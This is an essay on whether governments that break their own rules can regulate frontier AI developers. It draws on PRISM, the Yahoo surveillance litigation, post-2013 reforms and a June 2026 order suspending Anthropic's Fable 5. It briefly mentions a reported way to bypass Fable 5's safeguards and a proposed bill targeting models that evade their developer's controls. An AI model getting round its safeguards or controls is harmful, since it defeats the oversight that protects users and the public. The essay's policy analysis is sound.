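# Can governments that break their own rules regulate powerful AI developers?

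## The argument and what it would take for it to be true

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Regulating them means using the law to require steps they might otherwise skip, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, or to block the release entirely. Lawmakers, researchers and some of the companies have asked for such rules. A common objection, which has little to do with AI, is that governments cannot regulate these companies in practice because governments spy in secret, excuse their own misconduct and rarely punish the powerful.

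People who make this argument often cite PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected foreigners' communications from American technology companies without individual warrants. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency, disclosed it in 2013.

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. States break their own rules in secret when it suits them.
2. Powerful people and powerful firms seldom face punishment.
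3. Frontier AI developers are powerful, and the state finds them useful.
4. So states will not enforce rules on frontier AI developers.
5. So calls for such rules are not credible.

Few people publish the whole argument, but parts of it appear often. A columnist for Deseret News (2026) wrote in June that it had been easy to assume the AI companies' wealth and value to national security would make the government "bend the knee". Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, accused the Trump administration of promising the industry impunity. Neither writer drew the argument's conclusion. The columnist thought events that month had raised the possibility that the government would assert itself, and Kornbluh wanted a new way of governing AI.

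Evidence can partly settle the factual claims about secret rule-breaking, impunity and the developers' usefulness. It is not enough to settle the conclusions, which are predictions about cases that mostly have not happened yet. The last step also depends on credibility, meaning how far those under a rule expect officials to enforce it even when enforcement has drawbacks. A company deciding whether to spend a month on safety tests will consider how likely it is to be penalised for skipping them. If it thinks the chance is near zero, the rule fails before any official has to decide whether to enforce it.

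### Power, will and trustworthiness

Three separate complaints run together in the argument, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Power is the legal and practical means a state has to make a firm do or stop something. Anyone who thinks states lack it should be able to point to orders that companies defied without consequence, or to conduct that no existing law covers. Will is the readiness of officials to use that power against a firm that resists or has friends in government. The most revealing evidence here is sound cases that officials dropped or settled for little. Trustworthiness is how far people can rely on a state to use its powers only for the stated purpose and within the law. The evidence for it is how agencies have used their powers.

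A long list of unpunished firms does not show whether governments lack the power to punish them or the will. Prosecutors who bring a strong case and lose may lack the power, while those who never bring it may lack the will. PRISM is hard to interpret for a similar reason. People usually cite it as evidence about whether governments can be trusted, but it also suggests that they have power, because some of the richest companies in the world handed over data on the state's orders.

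A case from June 2026 shows how the three differ. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon told officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company switched the models off for every customer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the Commerce Department lifted the order within three weeks.

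The episode is unusually clear evidence that the government has the power to stop a frontier model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) also credited it with the willingness to do so. That is only loosely true. Anthropic complied at once, and it had gone to court against the Pentagon earlier in the year, so the episode is a poor guide to how officials would treat a firm that resisted, or one they liked.

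The order did badly on trustworthiness. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged it by four tests: whether the affected firm could know the rule, whether it could adjust its conduct beforehand, whether officials had clear legal authority, and whether they treated similar cases the same way. The commentary found fault or raised serious doubts on each, and noted that rival models with similar abilities received no such letter. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) made the general point that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

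Supporters of regulation can want a state to have a power without endorsing every use of it. When the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use of its models, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen remarked that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had called for oversight for years but opposed the Pentagon here. He replied that a person can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety, and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to let people through (Wiblin, 2026).

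Self-restraint means that a state obeys the limits on its own agencies, which is a different task from limiting private firms. The argument starts from a premise about self-restraint but reaches a conclusion about firms.

### How strong a conclusion?

People who make the argument also slide between conclusions of very different strength.

The boldest version of the argument is that regulation of powerful AI developers can never work. Snowden comes close to this view. TechCentral reported in June 2024 that he objected to the "AI safety panic" and predicted that attempts to control AI would eventually fail. His reason was that the technology changes too fast. That is a claim about governments' power, and it would be just as true or false if every government were honest. If the argument rests on bad government instead, one clear and lasting case of a state enforcing a costly rule against a powerful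 firm it needed would refute it.

A narrower conclusion is that regulation fails where the state's interests match the developer's. If so, rules on consumer fraud, for example, could succeed, but rules that would slow work the military or the treasury wants would fail. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a similar pattern, in which many policymakers since 2022 have come to believe that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. Abiri calls this reasoning fatally flawed and argues for stronger regulation, so accepting that the pattern exists doesn't require concluding that regulation is hopeless. Testing the narrower conclusion would require comparing cases to see whether enforcement gets weaker as a firm becomes more useful to the state, and a few notorious cases are not enough to show this.

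The mildest conclusion is that regulation works only with safeguards, such as published criteria, outside audits and courts that can review a decision. Much of the serious writing on the subject takes roughly this position, including a good deal by sceptics of government such as the think tanks Cato and R Street. Cato's commentary on the June order called on Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attacks state ownership of AI companies and accepts generally applicable regulation as a better tool. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control, and called for a technically capable agency, third-party audits and legal liability. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid heavy rules for now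 and build up the state's ability to regulate competently later. None of these positions supports the claim that calls for regulation are empty.

### Tabarrok's case from government incentives

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post from the blog Maximum Progress, bases the case against regulation on governments' incentives and hardly relies on scandals. Tabarrok divides AI risk into misuse, where people use AI to cause harm, and misalignment, where an AI system itself acts against human interests, and argues that governments are poor stewards of both. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe falls outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so officials have little reason to consider it. Tabarrok cites public debt and fossil-fuel subsidies as earlier examples. Officials do have reason to want military advantage and to please well-organised groups. Tabarrok's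 precedent is nuclear technology, which states regulated strictly. They still raced each other to build weapons, and they left civilian nuclear power to stagnate.

Tabarrok argues that successful campaigning does not solve the problem, because the same incentives can redirect it. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. Tabarrok says the act now obstructs solar and wind farms, while oil and gas have exemptions.

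This worry differs from the one about impunity, and in places the two conflict. Tabarrok does not fear that rules on AI will go unused. The state enforces the environmental act all too thoroughly, and Tabarrok writes that the act and related laws regulate the federal government more strictly than anything else. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that states ignore their own rules.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, questioned whether Tabarrok's advice follows from the argument about incentives. One of them, tlevin, agreed about the obstacles but thought the essay showed only that governments will regulate AI badly by default. To show that campaigning for particular rules does more harm than good, tlevin argued, Tabarrok would need to show that failures like the environmental act are more numerous, or more relevant to AI, than successes such as the Clean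 Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-damaging CFCs. Tabarrok answered that once people fear AI, that fear can build support for bad proposals as easily as for good ones. That may well be right, but nobody in the exchange made the comparison tlevin asked for, and without it the essay supports little more than caution about which rules to back.

Another commenter, David Mathers, objected to treating the "amount of government" as a single quantity. A state could leave the private laboratories alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so the prospect of militarisation is no reason to leave the laboratories alone.

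Tabarrok's 2024 claim that no government would consider rules on misalignment is out of date. By October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a bill in Congress that would let the government block a model on several grounds, including evading its developer's controls. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, dismissed it as a bad joke, but quoted a report that the bill's wording mirrors a California law already in force.

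### Two gaps in the reasoning

Even if enforcement has failed as often as the sceptics believe, it would be impossible only if some mechanism made it fail every time.

This problem came up in a 2023 debate about pausing AI development, which Scott Alexander recounts in *Pause For Thought*. Gerald Monroe argued that states could not keep to a pause, since many countries had built nuclear weapons. David Manheim replied that arms treaties had worked and that fewer states had nuclear weapons than otherwise would have. Both descriptions are accurate, but Monroe was asking whether the restrictions held completely, and Manheim whether they did any good.

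Alexander also relays an argument against the sceptics, that regulation tends to fail in a predictable direction, by blocking good things along with the bad. American drug approval is slow and costly, but most approved drugs are safe. The pattern is real, though Alexander's nuclear example omits the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and San Francisco's housing regulators, also on the list, never had to restrain an industry the state needed for defence. The sceptics' missing mechanism, if there is one, lies in that need or in regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

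The other gap is the step from "fails to restrain itself" to "cannot restrain others". Political scientists have treated these as separate problems for half a century. *Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal in National Affairs, examined the special difficulty one government agency has in changing the behaviour of another. According to Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, they concluded that government cannot regulate itself. Even if they were right, that would not show that government cannot regulate private companies.

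Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how public and private bodies in the United States comply with the same clean air and drinking water laws. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), publicly owned power plants and hospitals were on average 9 percent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance, and 20 percent more likely to have committed high-priority violations. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones. Regulators were also less likely to penalise public bodies. The state was therefore worse at restraining its own bodies than at restraining private firms.

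The gaps are moderate, and evidence about hospitals may not apply to an AI company worth a trillion dollars. Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is that public agencies have more reason than firms to fight a rule through political channels, and that the usual penalties may affect them less. A private developer that supplies the military and has influence with ministers could come to resemble a public agency in both respects. If that happens, regulating the developer becomes more like a government restraining itself, and the narrower form of the sceptics' conclusion becomes more plausible.

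Online debates about an AI pause are a plainer example of people conflating the two problems. Some participants fear that a US intelligence or military agency would secretly break any pause the country agreed to, and they cite Snowden's disclosures. These comments come from members of the public and carry no special authority. The fear is reasonable, but it concerns whether the government would restrain itself, rather than whether it could regulate companies. One participant replied that even a pause that governments secretly broke would take commercial profit out of the race. In other words, the rule could fail to restrain the state and still work on the companies.

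### Compared with what?

Distrust of governments settles little until someone says who should decide instead. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter called cousin_it asked Tabarrok why, if officials look no further than their own borders and terms of office, the danger should be entrusted to firms that care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms are better than governments at weighing the future, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer, for example, has no reason to exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This reasoning works for soil but much less well for a catastrophe whose victims would mostly be people with no stake in the company, and Tabarrok granted that firms' incentives are misaligned in important ways.

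The security technologist Bruce Schneier favors government regulation. His *AI and Trust* (2023) treats trust in strangers and institutions as confidence that they will behave reliably and predictably. It argues that the market will not produce trustworthy AI by itself, because companies behave only as well as the law and their reputations force them to. A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) offers a counterexample from 2026, when Anthropic found through its own testing that Mythos was dangerous and gave access only to a small group of companies, without a government order. This is a fair point, but one firm's restraint on one occasion does not protect against a competitor that skips the tests. Adam Gleave of the safety research firm FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*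 also rejects reliance on the companies.

The sharpest disagreement on LessWrong was between Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and the researcher Richard Ngo, who both expected regulation to go wrong often. Kokotajlo said that regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, but he supported carefully chosen rules because a world with no regulation of very powerful AI looked worse. Ngo replied that the sweeping rules some people wanted had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments might prove worse than companies at making AI safe. They disagree about how likely various disasters are. The history of state misconduct helps in estimating the risk of totalitarianism, but it is almost no help in estimating how dangerous an unregulated race would be.

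The state can intervene in AI even if lawmakers write no rules for it. The June 2026 order rested on export-control law, and the Cato Institute doubted that lawmakers had meant that law to cover AI models. Officials gave Anthropic ninety minutes. People concerned mainly about the government's trustworthiness therefore have to compare powers that officials improvise with powers that a statute defines and courts can check.

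## PRISM: how the state compelled technology companies

PRISM relied on a court-reviewed power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress debated Section 702 publicly and passed it in 2008, but the public learned of PRISM only when newspapers reported on Snowden's documents in June 2013.

That month a bipartisan group of senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, to investigate. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) describes the collection in detail, using facts that the intelligence agencies declassified for it. The agencies also reviewed a draft, which is a reason for some caution about the Board's judgments, but less about its description of how the program worked.

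### From certification to handover

Under FISA's ordinary rules, the government must apply to the FISA court, which sits mostly in secret, and show probable cause that a particular person is a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration intercepted international communications outside that process. The press exposed this in 2005, and the government later sought a law to authorize the collection. Congress passed a temporary law, the Protect America Act, in 2007, and Section 702 in 2008.

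Section 702 replaced separate court orders for each target with a yearly approval of the whole programme. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign a certification that lists the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, such as information about international terrorism, but names no individuals. The FISA court then reviews the targeting procedures, which govern how analysts decide that someone is a foreigner outside the United States, and the minimisation procedures, which limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans. The court also decides whether the arrangement satisfies the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. It does not approve the targets, and the government need not show probable cause against any of them.

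This review has had some effect, although the court relies heavily on the government to report its own errors. In 2011 the government admitted that another form of Section 702 collection, which draws on the internet's backbone, took in more than it had told the court. Judge John Bates ruled that parts of the NSA's procedures violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, and ordered the government to correct them or stop the collection. The government corrected them and eventually deleted the backbone data it had gathered.

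Once the court approves a certification, the government sends communications companies directives, which are binding orders to help with the collection. A company can challenge a directive in the FISA court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it.

PCLOB explains the next step with an invented suspect, John Target, a foreigner abroad who uses an American email service to discuss terrorism. The NSA selects his email address, and the FBI, acting for the NSA, passes it to the company. The company must then hand over everything sent to or from that address until the government withdraws the request. The NSA receives all of it, and the CIA and FBI may get copies. Analysts may not select a keyword such as "bomb", or a person's name, because neither identifies a particular account.

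The government estimated that it targeted 89,138 people under Section 702 in 2013. In mid-2011 PRISM supplied 91 percent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired under the section.

Americans cannot lawfully be targets, but when an American writes to a target, the government collects that message along with the target's other communications. Officials call this incidental collection, although it was predictable. Agencies may keep and use these messages within the minimisation rules, and may search the stored data for a particular American's communications. The Board called the scale of incidental collection unknown and potentially large. It judged the core of the programme constitutional, but thought that incidental collection and the searches for Americans' communications pushed the programme close to the limit of what the Constitution allows.

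### What the companies denied

Early reports in 2013 said that the government could search internet companies' databases directly for whatever it wanted. Techdirt's *Tech Companies Deny Letting NSA Have Realtime Access To Their Servers* compared the companies' replies. Apple, Facebook and Yahoo all denied giving the government "direct access" to their servers, and Google denied providing a "back door". Apple also said it had never heard of the programme. Techdirt found the wording suspiciously careful and wondered whether the companies were sending the NSA copies of all their data, but conceded that it had no evidence.

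The Board's account explains how a company could take part in PRISM every day and still truthfully deny giving the government direct access, because the company itself supplied the messages for the addresses the government sent. Yahoo's court records, which the government released in 2014, fit this description. In May 2008 officials sent Yahoo a list of accounts, and Yahoo's staff started surveillance on those they could find in its system. The New York Times' *Government's Threat of Daily Fine for Yahoo Shows Aggressive Push for Data* called the records perhaps the clearest corroboration yet of the companies' position. The records cover only one company, under the 2007 law.

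The denials were narrower than many customers probably realised. Most of the companies added that they released data only when the law compelled them to, but Section 702 allowed the government to demand a great deal of data without an individual warrant.

### The telephone records programme

That June, Snowden's documents also revealed a programme that people still confuse with PRISM. Under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the NSA collected records of Americans' domestic calls in bulk, but not what the callers said. PRISM collected the content of messages, but only from accounts that analysts had selected because they believed a foreigner abroad was using them.

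The legal basis for PRISM also differed from that of the telephone programme. The Board concluded that the text of Section 702 clearly authorised PRISM, but it had taken the opposite view of the telephone programme that January (Dilanian, 2014, *A thumbs-up for NSA Internet spying on foreigners*). Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015 but kept renewing Section 702 until letting it lapse in June 2026. The telephone programme is a better example than PRISM of the state stretching the law in secret.

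### Yahoo's refusal

The best evidence that the companies had little choice comes from Yahoo, the one that fought the government's demands. *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (Olsen, 2014) gives the Justice Department's account, sworn in May 2008 and declassified six years later. The government served directives on Yahoo under the Protect America Act on 8 November 2007. Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, replied the same day that the company would not help without a court order.

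In his letter, he objected that the surveillance could catch Americans travelling abroad, or at home writing to someone overseas. He also objected that the FISA court would review only part of the government's certification, under a lenient standard, and might not finish until months after Yahoo had begun handing over data.

Zwillinger also worried about lawsuits. The act protected companies that complied, but it was due to expire in February 2008, and a directive, which could last a year, might outlast it. Telephone companies already faced claims over their alleged role in earlier warrantless surveillance. A court order would give Yahoo separate immunity, so the company had a commercial reason to insist on one, regardless of its views on customers' rights.

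The government asked the FISA court to compel Yahoo on 21 November. In a 98-page opinion on 25 April 2008, Judge Reggie Walton ordered the company to comply. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2014), Walton held that foreign intelligence surveillance of this kind needed no warrant and that the government's safeguards made it reasonable. But he accepted that a company could argue for its customers' constitutional rights, which the government had disputed.

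Yahoo litigated at a disadvantage. Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA* quotes an account by Zwillinger and a colleague, Jacob Sommer. They could inspect Walton's opinion on 29 April but could not take notes. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government demanded an answer that day. The government also filed arguments and evidence that Yahoo never saw. Yahoo also did not see a decision from that January in which the court had reviewed the procedures for the surveillance at issue.

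Yahoo said on 6 May that it would not start complying until Walton had ruled on its request to suspend the order during an appeal. The Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if Walton refused the request and Yahoo still had not complied within 24 hours. On that schedule Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and more than $7 billion after twelve, roughly its 2008 revenue.

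Walton refused the request on 9 May. The order reached Zwillinger on 12 May, and Yahoo told the court that it had begun complying that day (Yahoo, 2014). Yahoo never paid a fine. That August the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISA court, upheld Walton's decision. Yahoo did not take the case to the Supreme Court. In a statement that NZ Herald printed, the Justice Department later defended the threat of fines as a way to secure compliance with a lawful order.

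Yahoo also had to keep the case secret. The court of review published a censored opinion in January 2009 that left out the company's name, and Yahoo's lawyers expected to wait 25 years before they could discuss the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B* records that Yahoo asked the court to publish the documents in June 2013, days after Snowden's disclosures, and that the government then agreed to let the company identify itself. Customers knew nothing of the case, but according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, the government had shown other companies documents from it, with the court's permission, to persuade them to hand over data.

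Later challenges had mixed results. In a 2014 opinion obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the FISA court ordered an unnamed company to obey a Section 702 directive it had refused. In 2022, Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with another company that it did not count as a communications provider for some of what a directive covered, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government appealed and lost, but Congress ended this limit on the government's power in 2024 by widening the definition of a provider.

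Refusing a surveillance directive is still expensive for a company, even though Section 702 has lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain in force until they expire, and that the FISA court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) put the possible penalty at $250,000 a day.

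### Evidence of power, and against trust

PRISM is good evidence that the American state has power over large technology firms, because Yahoo objected and still had to comply. Yahoo had capable lawyers and a serious constitutional argument, but it gave in on the day it received the order to comply immediately. The state was also able to keep it from telling its customers for five years. If every company had complied willingly, PRISM would be much weaker evidence, since they might have wanted to help or not cared.

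PRISM is a weak example of a government breaking its own rules. A statute authorized it, a court oversaw it, and the Board found no evidence of intentional abuse. The warrantless interception that came before it is a stronger example.

There are still good reasons for distrust. The government secured a broad legal power and used it on a scale the public could not see. Until 2011 it misinformed the court about part of the collection, intentionally or not. In the Yahoo case it relied on filings its opponent could not read or answer. Officials could do all this within a system of legal oversight, so a sceptic need not show that they broke the law to doubt that they would use new powers over AI developers with restraint.

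### Help is easier to compel than restraint

In the Yahoo case the government wanted something from a company, whereas regulating AI would often mean stopping a company from doing something the government also finds useful. Schneier's August 2013 essay *The Public/Private Surveillance Partnership* described this problem with personal data. Companies profit from collecting it and intelligence agencies use what they collect, so the government has an incentive to oppose laws that would limit the collection. On this view, PRISM is a sign of how close the government and the companies are, and a poor guide to whether the government would restrain them.

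This is right about the government's willingness to regulate. The officials who pursued Yahoo wanted the data, and nothing in the case suggests they would have worked as hard to stop Yahoo from collecting it.

The objection is less convincing about the government's power. Yahoo gave way to a court order backed by the threat of a fine that would have doubled each week, and a court can enforce a prohibition in the same way. Even a very rich company could not hold out for long, because the total would pass a trillion dollars in the twentieth week, although a judge might well refuse to let it get that far. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also shows that the government can make a company withdraw a product.

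Yahoo's case still differs from AI regulation in some practical ways. Setting up surveillance on a list of accounts cost Yahoo little, and the court order protected it from lawsuits. A developer that has to withdraw its best model loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, so it has far more reason to resist. The government could also tell quickly whether Yahoo was sending the data. If a developer secretly broke a limit on training, there might be no sign outside its data centres, and officials would need inspectors or reliable records to find out. Secrecy also prevented Yahoo from rallying its customers or Congress against the order, whereas a developer can campaign openly against a public rule.

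These differences matter more for some AI rules than for others. A duty to report accidents, hand over test results or admit outside evaluators is quite like a directive, because officials ask for something specific and can check whether they got it. PRISM is evidence that the state could enforce such duties if it wanted to, but much weaker evidence that officials would enforce a limit on building models that their own agencies want to use. The Pentagon's attempt this year to loosen Anthropic's restrictions is a reason to doubt that they would.

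## Whether courts and Congress restrained surveillance after 2013

After Snowden's disclosures, courts and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records and put some limits on Section 702, which suggests that states don't simply break their own rules when it suits them. But the government restrained itself most readily where the surveillance was least useful. No official faced charges for misleading the public, and judges dismissed several of the main lawsuits without deciding whether the surveillance was legal.

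### The end of the telephone records programme

The FISA court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records since 2006 under Section 215, which let the government obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Officials argued that every record was relevant, because some would eventually matter and analysts could not know in advance which ones. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court in New York held that this reading of "relevant" was too broad, because the NSA was storing records for investigations that did not yet exist. The judges did not rule on whether the programme was constitutional. They also did not halt it immediately, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was debating a replacement.

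Congress missed the deadline by about a day, then passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. From that November, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the FISA court's approval to request those linked to a particular suspect. The Act also required the government to publish significant FISA court opinions where possible and allowed the court to hear from outside lawyers.

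Even under the narrower system, the NSA received more than 500 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering about 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that companies had sent it records the agency had no right to hold, and it deleted all the call records it had collected under the Act. It stopped using the system soon afterwards, and Congress let the authority lapse in March 2020.

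This was real restraint, but the state gave up little. PCLOB had reported in 2014 that it could not find one terrorism investigation in which the bulk records had made a concrete difference. Officials had publicly credited the programme with catching Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom a jury convicted in 2013 of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), after the programme had ended, an appeals court in California held that the collection had been illegal and may have been unconstitutional. It also said the classified record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's importance. The judges still upheld the conviction because they found that the records had not tainted the trial evidence.

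### Pressure from Europe

European judges could disrupt the business of American technology companies, although they had no authority over the NSA. EU law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the data stays adequately protected. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could collect it through PRISM. The EU's highest court struck down the main transatlantic data agreement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. In the second ruling, the court found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no proper court in which to complain.

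President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order adding safeguards for foreigners. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), people in qualifying countries can now seek an independent and binding review of their complaints. The EU accepted a third agreement on that basis, and in September 2025 its General Court rejected a challenge to the agreement.

The Schrems rulings led to a remedy for foreigners that Congress had never offered them, although a later president could revoke the order that created it. The rulings did not reduce the surveillance, and the number of Section 702 targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

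### Clapper's testimony

On 12 March 2013, three months before the leaks, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." The NSA was then collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Wyden's office had sent the question a day ahead and later gave Clapper a chance to correct his answer, but he did not take it.

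After the leaks, Clapper told an interviewer that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later apologised to the Senate Intelligence Committee for a "clearly erroneous" statement and said he had been thinking of a different programme. He stayed in office until January 2017. The Justice Department never charged him, and the five-year limit on prosecution ran out in March 2018.

Clapper would have been hard to convict, because prosecutors would have had to prove that he knowingly lied, and because an honest answer in open session would have revealed a classified programme. He could still have declined to answer, or sent the committee a classified correction. The committee could learn the truth from its secret briefings, so he mainly misled the public. The episode supports the sceptics fairly well, because a senior official gave Congress a false answer about surveillance and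 retracted it only when a leak forced him to.

### Lawsuits that never reached the question

Most people who sued over surveillance had trouble proving that it had affected them. In February 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that lawyers and journalists could not challenge Section 702, because their fear that the government was collecting their messages was speculative. The government keeps its targets secret, so hardly anyone could have proved that their messages were being collected. In the telephone records case, the ACLU could show that its records were collected largely because Snowden had leaked an order to Verizon, and the ACLU was a Verizon customer.

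Plaintiffs who got further faced the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. In 2021, appeals courts rejected both *Jewel v. NSA*, a suit filed in 2008, and a challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

Criminal defendants have done a little better, since prosecutors must tell them when evidence comes from Section 702 surveillance. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled in December 2024 that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for the defendant's messages without a warrant. But the judge refused to exclude the evidence, finding that the agents had acted in good faith. Like Moalin, Hasbajrami gained little from a ruling that the government had broken the law.

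The FISA court has sometimes refused the government. In February 2025 it rejected a proposal to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the rules protecting Americans' information were too loose. It approved a corrected version in April. In most cases, the court still hears only from the government. Goitein (2026) told Congress that this happens too often, despite the 2015 reforms. She works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement.

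### The 2024 renewal

By 2024 the main dispute was whether officials should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for particular Americans' messages. On 12 April 2024 a House amendment to require one, with some exceptions, failed on a 212–212 tie. The House then passed the renewal of Section 702 by 273 votes to 147, and President Biden signed it on 20 April.

The law, known as RISAA, restricted surveillance in some ways and expanded it in others. It required FBI staff to write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for information about an American, and the Justice Department to audit every such search. It also largely banned searches whose only purpose was to find evidence of a crime. CyberScoop reported that supporters counted 56 reforms.

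But the law also widened the range of companies that had to help with surveillance. The new definition covered any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except hotels, homes, restaurants and a few others. Critics feared that the government could use it to make landlords or repair firms help. Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether it has. In January 2026, Goitein was still asking Congress to reverse the change. RISAA extended Section 702 for only two years, so Congress would have to vote again in 2026.

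### The oversight board

PCLOB was the institution best placed to inform that vote, and its 2014 report is still one of the best public accounts of PRISM. In 2023 the Board recommended, by three votes to two, that the FISA court approve searches for Americans in most cases. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the three members who had made up that majority, all chosen by Democrats.

With only one member left, the Board lacked the quorum it needs for most official business. Two of the dismissed members sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton held that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his ruling. The Board still released a review that September, which found that the agencies had updated their policies to match Biden's executive order. However, it could no longer act as the independent investigator that Congress had turned to in 2013.

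An administration that disliked the oversight removed the overseers without having to break surveillance law. A power to inspect AI developers would be vulnerable in the same way if it depended on a small board whose members a president could dismiss.

### Counting the FBI's searches

The government's best evidence of improvement is a steep fall in how often the FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans. The FBI first published a figure in 2022. Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) reported almost 3.4 million searches for 2021. The FBI changed how it counted searches in 2023.

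| Year to the end of November | Counting every search | Counting each search term once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3,394,000 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2023), the FBI at first counted every search, so an agent who looked up the same email address five times added five to the total. The new method counts the address once, however many people search for it. This cut the reported total for 2022 by about two-fifths without any change in what agents had done. The 3.4 million for 2021 and the 119,383 for 2022 are not directly comparable because they use different methods, but the total fell by about 95 percent under either method.

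One investigation also inflated the 2021 count. Dayton Daily News reported that about 1.9 million of that year's searches concerned possible victims of attempted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Without them, the total would have been around a million, and the drop from 2021 would still be very large.

Other rules push the count up. Agents can run searches in batches, and if one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. One person can also account for several search terms, such as a name, a passport number and two email addresses. The FBI's data covered only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets in 2025. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported another 7,724 search terms for Americans that year.

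*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, reports a 94 percent drop in FBI searches of Section 702 data between 2022 and 2025. A rule change plausibly explains part of the decline. The FBI's systems used to include Section 702 data in searches by default, but agents now have to choose to include it and explain why, which would discourage a lot of casual searching.

The official totals leave out an unknown number of FBI searches. In August 2024, four months after RISAA became law, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool that let agents pick out Americans' messages from Section 702 data. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI did not count or audit these searches, record the reasons for them or get the required approvals. The department had shut the tool down by March 2025, when the FISA court described the problem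 in an opinion.

The Brennan Center concludes that the true number of searches in 2024 is unknown and probably unknowable. That seems right, because the approval rules may well have reduced searching, but they also gave agents a reason to prefer a tool that the rules did not appear to cover, and both would lower the published figure. The same weakness would affect any rule on AI developers that relied on companies to decide what counts as an incident and report the total.

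### The secret ruling of March 2026

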